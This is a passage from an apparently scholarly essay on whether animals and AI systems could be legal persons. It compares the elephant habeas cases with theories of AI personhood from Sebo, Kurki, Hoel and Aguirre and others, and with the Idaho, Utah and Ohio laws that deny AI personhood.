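The arithmetic is hard to fault, but it is of little use to a judge. DiFiore made the species test the law of New York rather than giving it a one in four chance of being right, so a trial judge there cannot average it with the theories the court rejected. The drunk-driving comparison is also weaker than it looks. The people a drunk driver might hit are certainly persons, and staying sober is a small burden. With AI, it is uncertain whether there is any victim, and protecting one could be expensive. Sebo accepts that granting moral standing too freely could take resources from humans and other vertebrates, but he still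 thinks total exclusion is the wrong response.

Sebo agrees with DiFiore that recognizing an elephant as a person could lead to extending personhood much further, and he proposes "diving down the slippery slope headfirst." Advocates for elephants usually answer this worry by excluding insects and machines. Sebo thinks that this may win a case but block later progress. He would rather argue that even the furthest extension of personhood would be tolerable.

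One objection is that so many persons would demand too much. Sebo replies that their rights could be few and weak, and that a court might hear the claims of billions of chatbots in a single class action. He adds that treating vulnerable humans properly is also demanding. If the law still could not give these beings what they deserve, he would call that a tragedy, but they would still be persons, as are humans whom the legal system fails.

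The other objection is that the change would wreck the concept of a person. Sebo answers that the law already calls both children and adults persons without requiring adults to attend school. If the word proved too confusing, lawmakers could adopt another, such as "legal subject," or create an intermediate status.

These replies succeed by attaching very few rights to personhood. Happy's lawyers wanted a right that would have taken her out of the zoo, whereas a chatbot in Sebo's class action might get little more than a hearing shared with a billion others. Such limited personhood makes the upheaval DiFiore feared less likely, but it is also less valuable. Sebo says his argument has few, if any, immediate practical implications.

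Minimal rights may also be the wrong answer for a more advanced system. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) considers AI systems that might be the moral equals of humans or might fall far short. Giving them full rights risks sacrificing human interests for beings with nothing comparable at stake, while withholding full rights risks gravely wronging them. Giving a system only minimal rights reduces the first risk but would still wrong the system if it were fully a person.

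### Elephant behavior and chatbot conversation

All of this assumes that people can estimate how likely an AI system is to have a mind. For animals, scientists use what Sebo calls the marker method. They identify features that accompany sentience in humans and look for the same features in other species. The method suits chimpanzees and elephants because their brains are related to human ones, and because their behavior is not copied from human descriptions. When the elephant Happy touched the mark on her head, she was not imitating human accounts of self-recognition.

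Fahey reported that chimpanzees show depression when a member of their community dies. Forrest describes a 2022 exchange, which she finds eerie, in which Google's LaMDA system told Blake Lemoine, a company engineer, that it could not grieve and asked whether the same was true of him or his colleagues. Chimpanzees have never read about mourning, but LaMDA learned by predicting human writing, which often discusses it, so it could have produced those sentences whether or not it had any inner life.

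Imitation does not rule out a mind, since children also learn the vocabulary of grief from other people, but it makes the same behavior much weaker evidence in a chatbot than in an elephant. A chatbot's denials are no more reliable, because, as Sebo notes, developers appear to program chatbots to say that they have no welfare. Today's models are far more capable than LaMDA, and their better conversation makes their behavior even harder to interpret. Solum's 1992 proposal also asked for evidence from cognitive science. The animal cases offer no model for weighing that evidence, because the judges already accepted that elephants and chimpanzees have minds.

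### The model, the copy or the conversation

A habeas corpus petition has to identify the detainee. Happy was one elephant in one enclosure, but an AI company may run many copies of a single model, which together hold a million conversations at once. The candidate for personhood could be the model, each running copy or each conversation.

Whether we count models or conversations as candidates for personhood can matter more than the probability that each candidate is a person. Suppose that probability is Sebo's one in twenty. The expected number of persons is then 0.05 for one model, but 50,000 for a million conversations. Sebo mentions that the size of the AI population depends on how people separate overlapping systems, but he does not settle how to separate them. Forrest describes a similar difficulty in lawsuits over harm, where an AI might be spread across unrelated computers with no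 single off switch.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against AI personhood. They introduce the subject through a papal commentary of 1250 and modern company law rather than the animal cases. They argue that a being deserves the rights of a natural person only if it has a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes strongly good and bad experiences. They think current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built. They argue that even if these networks were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for such rights, especially in the leading systems, which are swarm-like.

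Like DiFiore, who feared that rights for one species would spread to others, Hoel and Aguirre make a slippery slope argument. They fear that almost any right granted to AI would lead to further rights until humans lost power. This worry fits AI better than elephants, because an AI system that could own property and make contracts could use those rights to gain influence, while Happy could not have gained influence by moving to a sanctuary. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that humans keep control of AI systems and that engineers choose designs with as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

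Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, reject the premise behind such precautions. They argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights, so there would be no probability to estimate. Sebo would presumably question their certainty, since a one in a thousand chance that they are wrong is enough for his argument.

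Hoel and Aguirre's test at least allows for evidence, and it separates persons from nonpersons differently than DiFiore's does. They tie natural personhood to rational and intelligent beings, so an elephant's case could depend on how much rationality they require. Happy fits the rest of the test well because she was a single subject who lived for 55 years, remembered, and could suffer. A court that adopted the test could free an elephant and reject a chatbot's claim without asking whether either was human.

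## Theories of legal personhood and the state laws that deny it to animals and AI

In her 2015 ruling against the chimpanzees Hercules and Leo, Jaffe remarked that the law sorts entities in an "all-or-nothing" way, as either persons or things. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) quotes her to support its premise that most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. It asks whether the law can keep treating AI systems as objects if they come to act more like people.

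A New York trial judge's remark about chimpanzees is weak support for a claim that also covers Europe and Canada. The remark also hides large differences among persons, such as those between a corporation and a human being. Alexander and colleagues address these differences by dividing persons into fictional and non-fictional. The law creates fictional persons, such as corporations, and can dissolve them when they stop being useful. It only recognizes non-fictional persons, such as human beings, whose basic rights rest on what they are. The authors call this recognition "legal identity," a term from the United Nations' work on birth registration.

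They then ask which status for AI would best keep the law free of contradictions and arbitrary exceptions. They tentatively conclude that today's systems should remain objects, but some future systems with sufficiently humanlike abilities should have legal identity. They advise against treating corporate personhood as a halfway step, because the law has no way to upgrade a corporation into the other kind of person.

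Happy would fit badly into this scheme. Her lawyers wanted one right for her, whereas legal identity brings a set of rights that includes due process and freedom from slavery. Corporate personhood would not have given her habeas corpus. Alexander and colleagues overstate when they write that the law universally treats animals as objects. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that a few courts outside the United States have recognized animals as holders of rights.

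### The orthodox view and the bundle theory

Under the orthodox view, one legal right or duty is enough for legal personhood. Liebman points out that even Gray, whose definition Peters cited against Tommy in the 2014 ruling, went on to say that someone with rights and no duties is a person. Gray therefore gives the argument that personhood requires duties less support than Peters suggested.

In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of his book on legal personhood, Kurki (2019) objects that the orthodox view turns too many things into persons. Liebman summarizes a more general objection from the book, that the orthodox view misclassifies either infants or animals, depending on what a right is. According to the will theory, rights protect the choices of those who can make them. Infants cannot make these choices, so they have no rights, yet the law treats them as persons.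 According to the interest theory, rights protect interests. A law against torturing dogs then gives dogs a right, which makes them persons, yet American courts say they are not.

A defender of the orthodox view could accept that dogs are already persons in a small way. New York's cruelty laws would then have made Happy the elephant a person before her lawyers went to court, so "person" would no longer describe what they were asking for.

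Kurki's alternative is the bundle theory, which treats personhood as a cluster of separate legal positions that he calls incidents. The passive incidents protect or benefit their holder, and include protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the ability to own property, and freedom from being property. The active incidents concern what the holder does. They are legal competences, such as the power to make contracts and file lawsuits, and liability for crimes and other wrongs. No single incident is necessary or sufficient for personhood. An infant is a person with most of the passive incidents and almost none of the active ones. Enslaved people in the United States were liable for crimes, although the law generally classed them as nonpersons.

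The theory has no exact threshold, and Kurki does not try to say whether AI systems should be persons. He uses it to separate questions that people conflate when they use the word "person". One is whether an AI system has ultimate value, meaning that it matters for its own sake. He imagines a Robot Welfare Act that bans cruelty to household robots because people believe the robots feel pain. If the robots do have ultimate value, the act gives them rights, but he doubts that it makes them persons. They would probably become persons if nobody could own them and the law treated trying to shut one down as attempted homicide.

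On the separate question of responsibility, Kurki imagines a trading system that decides whether to engage in insider trading by comparing the expected profit with the expected fine. A large enough fine would deter it, whether or not it felt anything. So would the threat of being switched off, because a disabled system cannot reach its goals. This is a good answer to Bryson's argument that punishment has no effect on a machine that cannot suffer, but it applies only to systems that pursue goals and take the law into account.

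### A captive elephant and a trading program

For AI systems in business, Kurki asks how far a system's money and debts are separate from its owner's, and whether anyone can overrule its decisions. Suppose a trading program runs up $10 million in debts. If the program is a bank's tool, the bank owes the full amount. If it runs a subsidiary with $2 million in assets, creditors can normally collect only that amount. The bank can still close the subsidiary, so Kurki does not count the program as a person. He compares the program to a slave in ancient Rome whose owner let him manage a fund, called a *peculium*, and could take it back at any time.

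The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has proposed a way to remove the owner. A founder would set up a limited liability company, use its operating agreement to put an AI system in charge, and then withdraw. A model US statute lets such a company exist for ninety days without members, and Bayern argues that the founder can waive this limit. Kurki does not vouch for the legal details, but thinks such an arrangement would make the AI system a legal person.

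The table compares an elephant in an American zoo with the bank's program and with an AI system in Bayern's company, assuming his plan works.

| Incident | Elephant in a zoo | Bank's trading program | AI running an ownerless company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life, liberty and body | Partly, since cruelty laws forbid torture but allow captivity | No | No |
| Owning property | Doubtful, since animal trusts are mainly for pets | No, it trades with the bank's money | Yes, through the company |
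| Not being property | No | No | In effect, since the company has no owner |
| Being the victim of a crime | Arguably, under cruelty laws | No | Yes, if someone defrauds the company |
| Making contracts and suing | No | No, its trades count as the bank's | Yes, through the company |
| Liability | No | No, the bank is liable | Yes, up to the company's assets |

Among the incidents of legal personhood, the elephant has a few protections and no legal powers, whereas the ownerless AI has extensive legal powers but no protection for itself. Kurki stresses that giving an AI system commercial powers does not imply that it has ultimate value. Conversely, a court that freed an elephant because she matters for her own sake would give no reason to let a trading program own a company.

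If Mari and Vaigai, the elephants in the Hawaiʻi case, won a right to liberty, they would immediately become legal persons under the orthodox view. Under the bundle theory, they would gain one important incident of personhood but still lack most of the others. A scholar of AI personhood who cited such a win as proof that a nonhuman can be a person in its own right would be relying on the orthodox view.

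### Gunkel and Gellers on robot rights

In *Robot Rights* (2018), David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, separates whether robots can have rights, which he treats as a question about what they are, from whether they should have them. Someone might think, for example, that robots can have rights but should not. Gunkel finds problems with every combination of answers. Drawing on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, he proposes starting from relationships instead. In his view, people first respond to another being as one that matters, and only then decide what properties it has.

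Kurki criticizes the same distinction in a 2017 article by Gunkel, arguing that whether something can hold rights is already a moral question, so the two questions cannot be fully separated. The relational approach also has a practical weakness, because a company can design a chatbot to win people's affection, while an animal that nobody visits may have no relationship to count in its favor.

Neither theory depends on the Nonhuman Rights Project's cases. Kurki's chapter on AI never mentions them. The litigation uses the method Gunkel rejects, since the petitions begin with scientists' evidence about what chimpanzees and elephants are like.

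Joshua Gellers, a political scientist, relies more on court cases. In *Rights for Robots* (2020), he compares decisions on animals and on nature from several countries. He develops a framework for deciding which kinds of personhood a nonhuman entity might have, then applies it to animal-like companion robots and humanoid sex robots.

New Zealand recognizes the Whanganui River as a legal person. Environmental cases like this one seem promising for AI because a river has no mind, but Alexander and colleagues argue that the person in such cases is really an organization of people with rights and duties concerning the river. If they are right, these cases support a corporate form of personhood for AI, with humans acting on its behalf, and do not show that a machine could have a claim of its own.

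### Courts that defer to legislatures

In the Happy ruling, New York's highest court wrote that discussion about protecting animals "should be directed to the legislature." The Connecticut court had taken the same position in 2019, and an Oregon court took it in 2022 in *Justice v. Vercher*, a lawsuit brought in the name of a horse. But the Oregon court added that Oregon law might someday recognize an animal as a person.

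In *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, Banteka (2021) studied how American courts decide whether an artificial entity is a legal person. She searched decisions from 1809 onward for terms such as "legal person" and "juridical entities" and ended up with 53 cases. She recorded which of 32 conditions the judges relied on. The most common, in 47% of the cases, was that a statute made the entity a person. The right to sue and be sued appeared in 40%, and personhood implied by a statute in 15%. Autonomy appeared in only 2%, and intelligence and awareness almost never appeared, although scholars of AI personhood discuss all three at length.

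Banteka concludes that existing law does not support personhood for AI and that legislators should be cautious about granting it. One of her reasons is that courts often describe an artificial person as a group of human beings, which an AI system is not. Three of her twelve lower state court decisions used that condition, and two of those, Jaffe's decision and the 2017 ruling on Tommy and Kiko, went against chimpanzees. These two rulings also make up most of her lower-court evidence that a person needs rights and duties. The Nonhuman Rights Project's defeats are thus part of her statistical case against AI personhood. Including them in a study of artificial entities is odd, especially since she excluded cases about fetuses because they concerned biological entities.

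Banteka's figures on autonomy and awareness are weak evidence about AI, because most of the other cases concerned companies, associations and public bodies, and judges had no reason to ask whether these were self-aware. Her finding that courts usually look to legislation to decide who is a person is more useful, since it shows that the judges who sent animal advocates to the legislature were following a common practice. Banteka also identifies a circularity in the courts' reasoning. Judges ask whether an entity can sue or make contracts, but it can do these things only if it is already a person.

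### The Idaho and Utah statutes

Two state legislatures have passed general bans on legal personhood for animals and AI. Idaho's 2022 law lists "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" and provides that they "shall not be granted personhood." The first draft used the word "animals," which would have included human beings. Two days after the first hearing, the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, replaced it with a version that used "nonhuman animals" and protected the status of corporations.

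Under Utah's 2024 law, a governmental entity, including a court or the legislature itself, "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven categories, among them AI, nonhuman animals, plants, bodies of water, astronomical objects and weather. A later legislature could repeal the law, so it mainly constrains courts, agencies and local governments.

Liebman reviewed recordings of the hearings and debates, in which Nichols said that the farming industry had raised the issue with her and that she wanted to protect Idaho's agriculture and natural resources. She warned about a tree in Georgia that owns itself, an orangutan whose legal personhood in Argentina had carried over to Florida, and a Texas brothel whose robots were about to get workers' rights. No court had ruled on whether the tree owns itself, an Argentine court had overturned the orangutan's personhood,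 and Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed rights for the robots.

In Utah, Walt Brooks, who sponsored a law against AI personhood, said that environmentalists and lawyers were using personhood as a weapon. He cited, among other examples, the habeas corpus petition for Happy, which he described as an attempt to call an elephant a "human being." The litigation therefore helped produce the law, even though Happy had lost.

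Liebman argues that the statutes conflict with both leading theories. Idaho and Utah have cruelty laws that protect animals for their own sake. On the orthodox view, those laws already make animals persons, which the new statutes deny. The bundle theory treats personhood as a set of incidents rather than a status that a government grants in one step, so it is unclear what the statutes forbid. If they forbid giving animals any incidents, they contradict the cruelty laws. If they forbid only the complete set, they achieve little, since even children lack some incidents. If they forbid giving animals enough incidents to make a person, nobody knows how many that is.

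A legislature may define a word however it likes, so the statutes' conflict with theory is not a strong objection by itself. Their vagueness is a more serious problem. Liebman asks whether a judge could give a sentient robot a right to a power source but no right to own property, and whether a city could tax an AI system. Utah's law defines personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person, which leaves unclear whether granting an AI system a single right would amount to personhood. Neither statute addresses companies run by AI systems, although both states still treat companies as persons.

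### The defense of these laws and the Ohio bill

Supporters of the statutes also made better arguments than the one about a robot brothel. Utah representative Norm Thurston said that existing laws can protect animals and that personhood would raise complicated questions, such as those about guardianship. State senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake particular rights without making it a person. This is close to Kurki's view that a being can hold some rights without being a person.

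Liebman objects that defining persons as human beings only lists who belongs to the category and does not explain why. He is right, but laws often define categories this way. A voting age of 18, for example, includes no theory of maturity, but everyone can apply it. Another argument for a ban on AI personhood is that it stops companies from blaming their machines. The main drawback is that a law passed in 2022 will also cover much later systems, whatever evidence emerges about their minds.

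Ohio's House Bill 469, which Ehrett supports, applies only to AI. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill declares AI systems nonsentient, denies them legal personhood, and bars them from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability. The news site Signal Ohio reports that the bill makes developers responsible for "any direct or indirect harm" that an AI system causes.

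This is more precise than the Idaho and Utah laws because it names the incidents of personhood that AI systems may not have. The ban on leading a business also seems to block Bayern's plan for an ownerless company. The declaration about sentience is harder to justify because a legislature cannot decide whether a machine feels anything the way it can decide who may own property. The liability rules would also work just as well without the declaration.

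A House committee held hearings on the bill on 21 October and 4 November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page, and the bill was still in committee in spring 2026. It will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the two-year session ends in December 2026. In 2023, North Dakota considered a broader ban that would have covered even corporations, but Liebman notes that legislators replaced it with an ordinary definition of "person."

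### Whether judges should leave the question to legislators

Liebman thinks the Idaho and Utah debates show that courts are wrong to defer to legislatures. Judges in the animal cases assumed that legislators would consider the question carefully, but the sponsors of the bans in those two states gave false examples and misdescribed what animal advocates want. He accepts that leaving the question to elected representatives is a credible position in the abstract. But when a claim rests on common law, which judges develop case by case, he thinks judges should decide it.

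His evidence shows that these two legislatures did a poor job, but not that courts would do better. The 2014 Tommy ruling relied on a dictionary that had misquoted its source. Voters can also replace legislators who decide wrongly, while a ruling by a state's highest court can stand for decades. Still, the debates weaken one argument for courts deferring to legislatures, that legislatures are better at gathering facts.

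Liebman's advice is also of little use where a statute already governs the question. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project challenged Utah's law, arguing among other things that it violates the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case that May, ruling that it was not a dispute courts could decide. If Hawaiʻi's supreme court agrees with Hiraoka that the state's habeas corpus statute has replaced the common law procedure, Mari and Vaigai's case will depend on what the legislature meant by "person."
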